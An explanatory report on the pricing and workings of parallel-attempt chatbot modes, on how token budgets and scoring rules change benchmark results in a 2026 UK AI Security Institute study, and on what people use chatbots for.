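In early 2025, most subscribers who wanted several attempts at a question had to open several chats and compare the replies themselves. By that summer, xAI and Google were selling modes that made parallel attempts and returned one finished answer, and OpenAI was selling a mode that probably worked similarly. These modes partly address the complaint about launch scores, because customers can pay to use the system that produced the scores. But the companies have disclosed little about how the modes work.

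| Mode | Price at launch | Number of attempts | How the system combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 pro mode (OpenAI, December 2024) | $200 a month | No figure | No description |
| Grok 4 Heavy (xAI, July 2025) | $300 a month | No figure | Agents compare findings |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google, August 2025) | $250 a month | No figure | Revises and combines ideas |
| Kimi K2 Thinking Heavy Mode (late 2025) | No price | Eight | Merges all eight outputs |

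### What ten times the price bought from xAI

Regular Grok 4 cost $30 a month and the plan with Grok 4 Heavy cost $300, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) attributes Heavy's results to "parallel test-time compute" but doesn't explain how the system reached its final answer. A news article, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, adds that several agents work on the input independently and then compare findings. That comparison could be a vote, a discussion, or one agent reading the others' work. An illustration in xAI's post shows three agents, but the real number may differ.

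xAI advertised Heavy as the first model to reach 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. Its score of 50.7% covers only the questions without images. Ordinary Grok 4 scored 41.0% on those at launch, so Heavy added 9.7 points. On the full exam, Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records* gives 38.6% for Grok 4 and 44.4% for Heavy, a gain of 5.8 points. Anyone who set the 50.7% beside the 38.6% would think that Heavy added twice as much as it did on the full exam.

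Tools raised Grok 4's score on the exam more than parallel attempts did. It scored 25.4% without tools, according to Scientific American, so running programs and searching the web added about 13 points. The $30 plan already included tools. On the GPQA science questions, Heavy raised the score from 87.5% to 88.9%, a gain of about three questions if xAI used the 198-question Diamond set.

### Deep Think and the medal it didn't win

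Google opened Deep Think to subscribers of AI Ultra, then its most expensive plan, in August 2025. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the system generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before answering. The ideas can therefore influence one another, unlike the independent samples in a majority vote. Google also trained the model to use longer reasoning paths. The company has not published the number of ideas, but even if it had, sending the same prompt to ordinary Gemini that many times would not reproduce Deep Think.

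The version of Deep Think that Google sold to subscribers was a variation of a model that had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That model took hours over a problem. The subscribers' version was faster but reached only bronze level in Google's internal evaluation. Google disclosed this in the launch announcement, so its customers had a better idea of what they were getting than readers of OpenAI's first o3 results did.

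Ultra, which cost $250 a month, allowed ten Deep Think prompts a day, according to Android Central's *Google breaks down Gemini’s daily limits for prompts and image creation*. A subscriber who used all ten every day paid about 83 cents a prompt, while one who subscribed just for Deep Think and used it once a week paid about $58 a prompt.

When the next version came out that December, Doshi (2025), a product director at Google, reported in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* that it scored 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 45.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with code execution. Doshi credited parallel reasoning for these results but didn't give Gemini 3 Pro's scores without Deep Think, so subscribers couldn't tell from the announcement how much the mode added.

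### What OpenAI means by Pro

OpenAI was the first of these companies to sell such a mode and has disclosed the least about it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* (2024) describes o1 pro mode as a version of o1 that "uses more compute to think harder", which could mean one longer attempt, many attempts, or both. OpenAI also said that outside experts found the mode's responses more reliably accurate and comprehensive.

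OpenAI's description of the next version was no clearer. *Introducing GPT-5* says GPT-5 pro has "extended reasoning", which sounds like a longer attempt, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* says it combines extended reasoning with parallel compute. The makers of Kimi evidently also thought it used parallel attempts, because they used its official score as the GPT-5 equivalent of their own parallel mode. They are probably right, but customers can't confirm it from OpenAI's descriptions.

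### Eight attempts merged by a model

Kimi K2 Thinking is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a footnote to the model's announcement, Moonshot explains that Heavy Mode runs eight "trajectories" at once and then "reflectively aggregates" them into a final result. A trajectory is a complete attempt, including any web searches and programs the model runs. "Reflectively aggregates" appears to mean that a model considers the eight outputs and writes a new answer.

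Unlike a majority vote, this step can use the reasoning as well as the final answers. If five attempts at the earlier problem about the bike trip with two stops answer 40 miles and three answer 25, the vote returns 40. A model that reads all eight solutions might detect that the five answering 40 ignore the second stop, and return the correct answer, 25. It could also return an answer that none of the eight attempts contains, which a vote cannot do.

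Merging also works for texts that a program can't count as votes, such as eight complaint letters to a landlord. A model could combine the clearest opening from one letter with the relevant law from another, even if only one of the eight attempts had found that law online.

However, the result of merging answers is much harder to predict than the result of a vote. A model that merges answers can accept a fluent wrong solution and discard a correct majority. If the same model made the attempts, it may also miss the errors in them, as in Chen and colleagues' Filter-Vote.

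Kimi doesn't specify how much of each attempt the merging step reads, but the step can't always read everything. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Kimi allowed up to 96,000 thinking tokens per question. Eight attempts at that limit would produce 768,000 tokens, three times what the model could take in during the tests. The merging step probably reads the final replies, perhaps with condensed notes.

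The main score in Kimi's announcement, 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, didn't use Heavy Mode. Kimi blocked access to Hugging Face during the test because the site could leak benchmark material. Without the block, the score was 51.3%. Access to the site therefore raised the score by 6.4 points, slightly more than Grok 4 gained from Heavy on the full exam.

Kimi also warned that its chat site might not reproduce its benchmark scores, because the chat version used only some of the tools and took fewer turns with them. The announcement includes no price or usage limit for Heavy Mode and no instructions for switching it on.

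### The price of one hard question

A developer can build a vote or an eight-way merge through a company's API, and then pays for every token. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gives the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose a hard question takes 500 input tokens and the model writes 20,000 tokens, most of them reasoning. Asking it once costs

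500 × $8 / 1,000,000 + 20,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.80.

The table repeats the calculation for two cheaper models. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, it uses the price from 1 December 2026, when the introductory rates of $2 and $10 were due to double, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026).

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Asked once | 8 times | 64 times |
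|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.80 | $6.43 | $51.46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $0.40 | $3.22 | $25.73 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.20 | $1.61 | $12.86 |

These models won't all write 20,000 tokens for the same question, so the rows are only a rough guide to which is cheapest. But 20,000 tokens is a realistic length for a model at a high setting. When Willison asked GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the drawing cost 89 cents, the price of about 22,000 output tokens.

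Fifty dollars might be reasonable for an engineer who would otherwise spend a day on a calculation, but hardly anyone would pay it for help with homework. Eight attempts with the cheaper Sol cost twice as much as one with Astra. Whether they would be more accurate depends on how often Sol makes the same mistake across attempts.

Long documents add less to the cost than one might expect. OpenAI charges Astra users $0.40 per million tokens for input it has recently processed and stored, a twentieth of the normal price (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The system can often reuse a contract supplied with the question, but it has to generate new reasoning for each attempt.

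### Why the wait hardly grows

A provider can run separate attempts at the same time, on different chips or on the same ones. xAI's illustration of Grok 4 Heavy shows three agents, each with about ten minutes left, and a total thinking time of ten minutes. The provider still has to do the computation for all three.

A complete vote adds some delay because it has to wait for the slowest attempt. If one attempt in ten runs past ten minutes, at least one of eight attempts will do so 57% of the time, and at least one of 64 almost certainly will. A merging step adds more time because it can't start until the attempts have finished. Answers from Gemini 3 Deep Think usually took a few minutes, according to 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra*.

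### Getting the same vote for less

Many votes are decided before the last attempt. In a vote of nine attempts with two possible answers, the result is certain once one answer has five votes, so stopping there always produces the same winner as the full vote. If the model gives one answer 90% of the time, the vote takes 5.6 attempts on average, 38% fewer than the full nine. If the model is evenly split, the vote takes 7.5 attempts on average, 16% fewer.

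Saving more than about half carries some risk that further samples would have changed the winner. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* and similar methods from 2026 carry that risk. So does Bahuguna's rule of drawing 64 samples only when the first eight don't mostly agree, though it barely changed accuracy. At Astra's prices, the rule would cost $6.43 per question when the first eight samples mostly agree and $51.46 when they don't. If sampling stopped early on half the questions, the average cost would fall by 44%, to about $29.

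Early stopping gives up some of the speed of parallel attempts. If a system runs up to nine ten-minute attempts one after another and stops after five, the user waits 50 minutes. If it starts all nine together and they finish at about the same time, stopping early saves almost no computation. Running them in small batches is a compromise.

A system can also prune attempts, abandoning some partway through. This can save money even when every attempt starts at once, but the system has to judge unfinished reasoning and may discard the only attempt that was on the right track. Another approach is to give more weight to answers the model is more confident in, so that a reliable result needs fewer samples. This only helps if more confident answers are more likely to be correct, and the models' own probabilities helped little in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Bahuguna.

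### Paying for a longer attempt instead

A user can also spend more on a question by asking it once at a higher effort setting. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, publishes the cost of doing this on CursorBench, its test of programming tasks taken from real sessions with the tool. The table shows its July 2026 results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

| Effort | Score | Cost per task | Tokens per task |
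|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.2% | $5.70 | 18,882 |
| Medium | 69.8% | $8.27 | 28,507 |
| High | 70.6% | $10.81 | 37,173 |
| Extra high | 72.0% | $13.74 | 48,754 |
| Maximum | 72.9% | $18.02 | 63,842 |

Going from low to medium effort added 5.6 points for $2.57, while going from medium to maximum added only 3.1 points for another $9.75. Cursor warns that small differences between scores may not mean much, so the last few steps are particularly poor value unless a failed task is expensive.

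Three attempts at low effort would cost $17.10, slightly less than one at maximum. If every task had the same 64.2% chance of success, at least one of the three attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The real figure must be lower, because some tasks are much harder than others and the model will fail them repeatedly. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. Cursor's tasks are ambiguous and involve several files, so two good solutions would rarely match and a majority vote wouldn't work.

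Three cheap attempts could easily beat one expensive attempt if reliable tests can pick out a working program. Otherwise, medium effort looks like better value than a second low-effort attempt, which would bring the total to $11.40.

Repeating a task like this costs more than one would estimate from the token counts. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, so even if all 63,842 tokens at maximum effort were output tokens, they would account for only $3.19 of the $18.02. Most of the rest presumably comes from the model rereading files and its own earlier steps (it took 76 on average). A parallel system would have to repeat this rereading in every attempt.

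The choice of model can matter far more than effort or the number of attempts. Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% at $0.55 a task, about the same as Fable 5 at low effort, for about a tenth of the price. Cursor designed both the model and the test, so the comparison needs some caution.

Raising the effort setting can raise costs as much as running parallel attempts. Willison's pelican drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort and 88.71 cents at maximum, almost as much as eight drawings at high effort.

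### What the plans include in December 2026

From October 2026, Google offers Deep Think to subscribers to AI Pro as well as the more expensive AI Ultra, according to its *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, which describes the mode as "maximum parallel reasoning". 9to5Google's *Google details Gemini’s daily prompt and image gen/edit usage limits* gives the price of AI Pro in 2025 as $19.99 a month, and Ultra now starts at $100. If AI Pro's price is still about the same, the lowest price for Deep Think has fallen from $250 a month to roughly $20.

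OpenAI includes Pro models in plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* describes the more expensive plans as offering more use and, at $500, a faster version of Astra, but OpenAI still doesn't explain how the Pro models work. The same page prohibits subscribers from extracting data automatically, so someone who used a script to ask ChatGPT the same question 64 times and collect the replies would probably break the rules. A developer who wants a majority vote over repeated answers has to pay for it through the API.

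It has become harder to tell how many hard questions a plan covers. In 2025, Google limited subscribers to ten Deep Think prompts a day. It now gives them a computing allowance that refreshes every five hours until they reach a weekly limit. Deep Think uses up the allowance faster than an ordinary prompt does, but Google doesn't say how much faster. Ultra subscribers get 5 or 20 times the AI Pro allowance, depending on what they pay.

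The allowance can also change. McNeal (2026), in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits*, reports that one user measured a drop in the larger Ultra plan's weekly allowance, from the equivalent of about 2,200 units of API use before 1 December to nearly 1,300 after. This is one person's measurement, though other subscribers also complained that they were running out sooner.

OpenAI openly cut the allowance on its $200 Pro plan. It stopped selling new subscriptions on 10 September because of demand for GPT-6 Astra, then brought the plan back at the end of the month with about half the previous allowance, according to *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI argued that cheaper models and the removal of a five-hour cap would make up for the reduction. Existing subscribers kept their old allowance until 29 October.

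These cuts make more sense given how cheaply the companies sell subscriptions. In *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) call the plans "highly subsidized" and estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up more than 40% of the computing it uses to run its models. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, had calculated in June that a $200 Claude plan could use $8,000 worth of tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's API price, $200 pays for fewer than four 64-answer votes on the hard question in the example above, while $8,000 would pay for about 155. The number a subscription would actually cover depends on the model and the type of work, because subscriptions don't charge for tokens in the same proportions as the API.

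The best-known scores of late 2026 mostly come from effort settings, not from these modes. In its November ranking, Artificial Analysis compared OpenAI's new models with Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 at their top effort settings. Google's published results for Gemini 3.5 Flash also came from single attempts. In the Gemini app, subscribers can choose low, medium or high effort, but higher levels use up the weekly allowance sooner.

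## The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests: how the test rules change the score

Like subscribers who choose an effort setting, anyone who runs a benchmark must decide how much computing a model may use on a question. They must also decide how many answers the model may submit and which one counts. In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published measurements of how much these rules change the score. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they let models work for far longer than most testers do and submit one answer after another.

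### Long runs and repeated answers

The main experiment covered three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model took five tests. Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench need only written answers, and HealthBench grades replies to health questions against criteria written by doctors. On FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and TerminalBench (tasks done by typing commands), the models could also run programs.

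For each task, a model made five runs without feedback and five with it, and it could submit up to 999 answers in each run. Without feedback, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. With feedback, the software showed whether the answer was correct, or how many points the answer had earned on HealthBench, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. When a run's text exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary and continued.

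The token limits for these tests ranged from 5 million to 30 million per run, but few runs outside TerminalBench reached them. A second model stopped a run when three or more answers in a row were effectively the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without feedback ended that way.

McFadyen and colleagues also used results from the Institute's earlier runs of two cybersecurity tests. One has 71 puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Ten models took the first, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and five took the second, with up to 100 million.

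### What larger budgets added

The table compares scores at the limits other testers normally use with scores at the study's limits, averaged over the six models and both kinds of run.

| Test | Tasks | Usual token limit | Study's limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
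| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied between models, with a spread of 10 or 11 points around each average. On FrontierMath, 11.7 points equals between one and two problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

The three small gains don't all mean the same thing. On HealthBench, the models got about 600 times the usual limit and barely improved. On TerminalBench, the limit rose by only about a third, because other testers already allow so much. A rough way to put the tests on the same scale is

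gain per tenfold increase = gain / log₁₀(study's limit / usual limit).

This gives about 12 points for FrontierMath, 9 for TerminalBench, 6 for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. The figures are approximate, since some of the usual limits count only the model's output and the TerminalBench limit is estimated from time limits. But the budget does seem to matter on TerminalBench, because all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. All ten models tested on the cybersecurity puzzles were still improving at 50 million.

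### Four scores for the same exam

In their main analysis, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way to identify which one. This rule is much more generous than marking a single reply. The first two figures below follow from the gains and ratios they report for Humanity's Last Exam.

| What counts as a success | Share of questions |
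|---|---|
| The first answer is correct | about 24% |
| Any answer in one run is correct, without feedback | about 33% |
| Any answer in one run is correct, with feedback | 49.5% |
| Any answer in any of ten shorter runs is correct, half of them with feedback | 60.6% |

All four rows describe the same six models on the same 100 questions, so the useful comparison is between rows. The percentages aren't comparable with published scores for the exam, because the 100 questions are a small selection that excludes multiple-choice questions. The top row represents someone who asks once and reads the first reply.

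The third row requires someone who can tell the model when it is wrong. With a history question, a person who can do that usually knows the right answer already. A programmer can check the answer by running tests, but feedback helped less with software. On SWE-Bench Pro, submitting more answers added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, compared with 25.2 and 9.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether a run eventually succeeded.

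McFadyen and colleagues also tried marking only the first or the last answer of each run without feedback, which they consider arguably closer to real use. They report in a footnote that scores fell on most of the tests, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct solution once they had it. The lack of a drop can only apply to the last answer, since the first was correct much less often.

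In a small trial, also mentioned in the footnote, a language model chose among the answers and recovered much of the lost score on some tests. A user without an answer key may therefore be able to score well above the first row, though the study doesn't establish how far above.

### One long run or ten short ones

A tester with 5 million tokens per task can use them all in one run or divide them among ten runs of 500,000. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options by reanalysing their existing runs. They pooled the runs with and without feedback and counted a task as solved if any run produced a correct answer within its share of the tokens.

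| Test | One run | At least one of ten runs | Gain in points | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | 28.3 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | 18.9 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | 2.8 | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | 2.8 | 9–10 million |

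Ten attempts help most with questions that need only a written answer. A model that misremembers a fact or starts from a bad idea may do better if it starts again, and a new attempt takes few tokens. Repairing software takes long, connected work, so a run with a tenth of the tokens may stop before finishing. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs were no better than one until each had more than 2 million tokens.

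The scores for ten runs are pass@10, which is the upper limit for a majority vote, and a vote may score well below it. The limit is especially high here because each run could submit many answers, and a correct one counted even if the model later abandoned it.

McFadyen and colleagues wanted to know how much independent restarts helped, and didn't measure a majority vote. Several of the tests have no obvious way to count votes, but on Humanity's Last Exam, where many answers are short, a vote over the same runs would have been informative.

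The HealthBench result needs more caution than the others because HealthBench gives partial credit, so the researchers had to decide what counted as solving a task. Elsewhere in the paper, they count a task as solved if a run scores above 0.38, the median for a run. The figure of 0.501 fits that rule, since about half of the runs score above the median. The 0.784 therefore means that on 78% of the tasks, at least one of ten runs earned more than 38% of the points, not that the models gave good health advice 78% of the time.

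Errors in marking may have raised that figure too. The marker was GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. Its HealthBench scores typically differed from those of two stronger models by about 0.24, about equally often in each direction. Such errors cancel out in an average, but they can raise pass@10, which needs only one success, so McFadyen and colleagues' argument that they cancel out doesn't hold there. If a reply deserves 0.30, an error of that typical size would push it past 0.38 about 37% of the time, and ten independent errors would do so at least once 99% of the time. The real effect is smaller because the errors weren't independent. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, because the marker accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

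### Newer models gained less

On all five tests, newer models tended to gain less than older ones from replacing one long run with ten short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all solved fewer problems with the ten short runs, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. Splitting the tokens can lower the score because some problems need more than a tenth of them, and newer models seem better able to use a long run to find and fix their own mistakes.

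This agrees with the shrinking gains from voting on school mathematics and law-school questions, but it is weak evidence by itself. With six models, none of the five trends would be statistically significant on its own by the usual test. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so one problem is worth more than eight points. Those problems were also public, so the newer models may have seen some in training, which would leave less room for extra attempts to raise the score.

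The study also used the same fairly simple set of tools for every model. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what more elaborate systems could achieve. That seems right for someone prepared to build such a system, but a casual user could get worse results.

### Too generous for one user and too strict for another

The generous rules considerably overstate how well a chatbot does for someone who asks it once. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score with ten runs is about two and a half times the first-answer score. Part of that difference comes from feedback and part from counting answers the model abandoned, and someone who asks once gets neither benefit.

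A determined user may get much more out of a model than an ordinary test suggests. Someone trying to break into a company's network can keep trying and can see whether an attempt worked, so a test that allows many attempts with feedback is realistic. Cost needn't be an obstacle either, as McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of about $80 for earlier runs of The Last Ones. A safety tester who stops a model after a few hundred thousand tokens could conclude that it can't carry out an attack when it has only run out of tokens.

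Tight limits can also hide progress, because two models that score similarly at a low limit may differ widely at a high one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the newer ones generally kept improving as the limit rose. The newer models' gains across the tests came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less from using fewer tokens.

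Readers often can't tell which error to expect, because many testers don't publish their limits. The researchers checked 61 sources that report results on these tests, including company announcements and public leaderboards. Of these, 69% left out the token limit, 56% left out the number of runs per task, and 46% left out the number of answers allowed per run.

### What Artificial Analysis counts

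The October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a leaderboard covering dozens of models, combines nine tests into one number, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Each test is run one, three or five times. Repeating a test makes the average more stable, as in the parcel example, and no test counts only the best of several tries. These rules approximate what someone gets by asking once at the same effort setting.

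Artificial Analysis generally runs smaller tests more times. It runs a set of 40 physics problems five times and a set of 3,000 factual questions once. The exception is AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office projects, which it runs only once even though the test has just 91 tasks and makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis may have decided that repeating it would cost too much.

Epoch AI repeats its tests more often, running most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond, and shows a margin of error beside each score. When its results differ from other testers', it suspects differences in settings, but it often can't check because the others don't publish their prompt or temperature.

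The way answers are marked can also change a score. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to better models for marking answers, and scores rose slightly although the tested models hadn't changed. The rankings stayed largely the same, so the switch matters little when comparing two models on the current list, but it matters more when comparing a new score with one from before the switch.

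### The same questions in 26 formats

A ranking can change even when the number of attempts stays the same. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, put the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions to 12 open models in 26 ways, varying the order of the options, the wording and labels, and the method of reading the answer. These choices are part of the harness, the software and rules that surround a model during a test. Every model took its top-scoring token at each step, so none of the variation came from random sampling.

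Google's gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89%, depending on the test format. It came first in 16 formats, and Alibaba's qwen3-14b came first in eight. Two others of the 12 models came first in one format each, by three questions or fewer. Labelling the options with digits instead of letters was enough to put qwen3-14b ahead, whatever order the options were in.

The very low scores probably matter little to people who use chatbots. In two of the formats, the tester picked the option whose text the model rated as most probable, regardless of what the model would write. This method produced the lowest score of any model and dropped gemma4-31b to ninth or tenth place. Some widely used testing software works this way by default, but no one uses a chatbot this way. The effect of digits and letters is more worrying because it appeared in written answers and a tester could easily overlook it.

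Parupudi goes further and argues that neighbouring models on the leaderboard tie on the questions they both answer consistently, meaning that each model's result is the same in all 26 formats. Each pair of neighbours has only 72 to 336 such questions, which will often be too few to separate two similar models. Parupudi accepts that a larger set might separate some of them, and doesn't assume that the results carry over to the leading commercial models or to tests other than multiple choice.

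### When the answer is always A

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven open models on four benchmarks and found a more basic fault in one of them. The correct option was A in all 500 of their TruthfulQA questions. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning had scored at least 99.6% on a sample of these questions. After the researchers shuffled the options, its best score was 10%, below the 23.8% that always answering A would have scored.

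The same model did very badly on GSM8K for the opposite reason. It scored between 0.8% and 4.2%, mainly because the marking program found no final answer in at least 95% of its replies. A more lenient program found the correct answer in 45% to 51% of them. The limit of 512 tokens per reply may have cut many of them short. A person reading the replies would have found more answers than the strict program did, but the model would still have been frustrating to use.

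Manik and Wang were mainly interested in what it takes to run each model. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the highest combined score, 77.6%, but needed 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B scored 75.8% with 15 gigabytes and answered in about half the time. The difference in score wasn't statistically significant, so the smaller model looks like the better choice for most people with their own hardware.

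Manik and Wang also compared the models under memory limits of 16, 24 and 48 gigabytes, and the smaller model won each time. The result at 48 gigabytes is a little unfair, since the larger model needed 48.067. Still, a business with a 24-gigabyte graphics card couldn't have run the top-ranked model at all in this form, and it couldn't have learned that from a table of accuracy scores.

Developers who run open models sometimes can't reproduce the published scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face. Only 12 were about benchmarks, and about half of those described this problem. In one, a user measured 66.64 where the published figure was 68.4. A gap that small could come from different settings or from chance. Six or so threads are too few to show how common the problem is, and users complained far more often about getting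 permission to download a model.

### A curve instead of a number

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the rules of the test along with a curve showing how the score changes with the amount of computing. Noam Brown made a similar proposal in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. He argued that single scores obscure trends in both capability and safety.

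Suppose one model scores 60% at 10 cents a question and 64% at $5, while another scores 50% and 80% at the same prices. The first is better for everyday questions, and the second is better for a research problem worth spending money on. If the tester reports only one score per model, the winner depends on which budget the tester happened to choose. A graph of each model's score against price would let buyers compare the models at their own budget.

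In the Institute's version, each run has a final score sᵢ, which is 1 or 0 on most tests, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. With N runs, the height of the curve at t tokens is

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ, summed over the runs with κᵢ ≤ t.

Producing a curve doesn't require a separate run for each point. A tester who has run a model to 10 million tokens can read off the result at 1 million from the same run. For votes, a tester can get results for smaller groups by drawing them from the samples already collected.

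One drawback of the formula for ordinary users is that the curve can never fall. Once a run has produced a correct answer, it counts as a success at every higher budget, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. Real accuracy can fall as a model keeps working, as it did on HealthBench, or as votes accumulate. A curve for users should show, at each budget, the accuracy of the answer they would receive if the system stopped there.

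Cost is still an obstacle to long runs. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that rising computing costs were squeezing the researchers who evaluate leading models, and that some testers were getting far less time with a model before its release. A small group with a week and a fixed budget might reasonably prefer one careful measurement to a curve based on a handful of tasks.

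The other objection is that buyers want one number. A manager choosing among 30 models won't study 30 curves for each of nine tests. Artificial Analysis says its index may not suit every use but is a more useful summary than any other available. The demand is real, but a single number can hide a great deal even when the budget is fixed. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, whose total of 26.0 combines 40.6 for knowledge work with 13.0 for science.

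A leaderboard can provide both. Artificial Analysis already lists some models separately at low, medium and high effort, and publishes the average cost per task, so its readers can see several points on a curve. A company announcing a model could print the curve below the score for a single reply at the default setting. The benchmark questions would still be clearer than many real requests, but customers would know which score was measured at the settings they had.

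## What people ask chatbots for, and why few of them set up a vote

A program can count votes when the answers are numbers or letters, as on AIME and GPQA, but not when they are five versions of a polite email. How many people could use a majority vote therefore depends on what they ask chatbots for, and chatbot companies have published a fair amount of data on this.

### What the usage data cover

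The most detailed figures for ChatGPT come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, some while also holding posts at Harvard or Duke. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each, and had a language model sort each message into one of 24 categories. They also gave the model up to ten earlier messages, because a request like "10 more" means nothing by itself. No person read any of the messages, but the researchers checked the sorting against human judgments on a public set of conversations.

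The sample covers ChatGPT's free and individual paid plans. It leaves out business and school accounts, users who said they were under 18, anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in, and programmers who use the models through the API. It therefore probably understates both technical work and homework.

By mid-2025, users asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan, in 29% of messages. Writing and looking up information each made up 24%. A year earlier, writing was the most common use at 36%, and looking up information made up 14%. Technical help, which includes programming and calculations, fell from 12% to about 5%, possibly because programmers had moved to specialised coding tools.

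The same three uses still led in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), while requests involving images and other media had grown to 7.8%. Use has also become more personal. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages fell steadily through December 2025. OpenAI now updates these data regularly, most recently to September 2026, but they still leave out company accounts and its coding tool Codex, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026).

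Anthropic (2026) instead sorted conversations with Claude by their main output for its June Economic Index report, using more than 30 categories. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures cover Anthropic's chat app and Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, but not its coding tool, Claude Code.

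### Which answers a program could count

Neither company sorted requests by whether two answers to the same request can be matched, so the last column of the table is an inference from the names and descriptions of the ChatGPT categories. The shares for writing, information and media are from mid-2025, and the other shares are averages over the whole sample.

| Request | Share of messages | Could a program count matching answers? |
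|---|---|---|
| Mathematical calculation | 3% | Yes, nearly always |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | Only by running the programs |
| Looking up information | 24% | Yes for a single fact, no for a recipe |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | The result of an exercise, but not the explanation |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | Rarely |
| Writing and editing | 24% | No, apart from very short texts |
| Images and other media | just over 7% | Rarely |
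| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | No |

Calculations are the one category that clearly suits a vote, and 3% may overstate their current share, since technical help as a whole was shrinking. Adding every request for information would raise the total to 27%. That is too high because the category includes recipes, products and current events, but some requests for information do suit a vote. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a runner, who might ask for the Boston Marathon qualifying times or for a training plan. The qualifying times should be the same for everyone who asks, so a program could compare five answers, whereas five training plans for the same runner could reasonably all differ.

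Even for the qualifying times, a vote may not help much, because a model that learned last year's times will probably give them each time. The runner would do better to check the race's website. So a vote would help much with only some of the requests whose answers a program could count.

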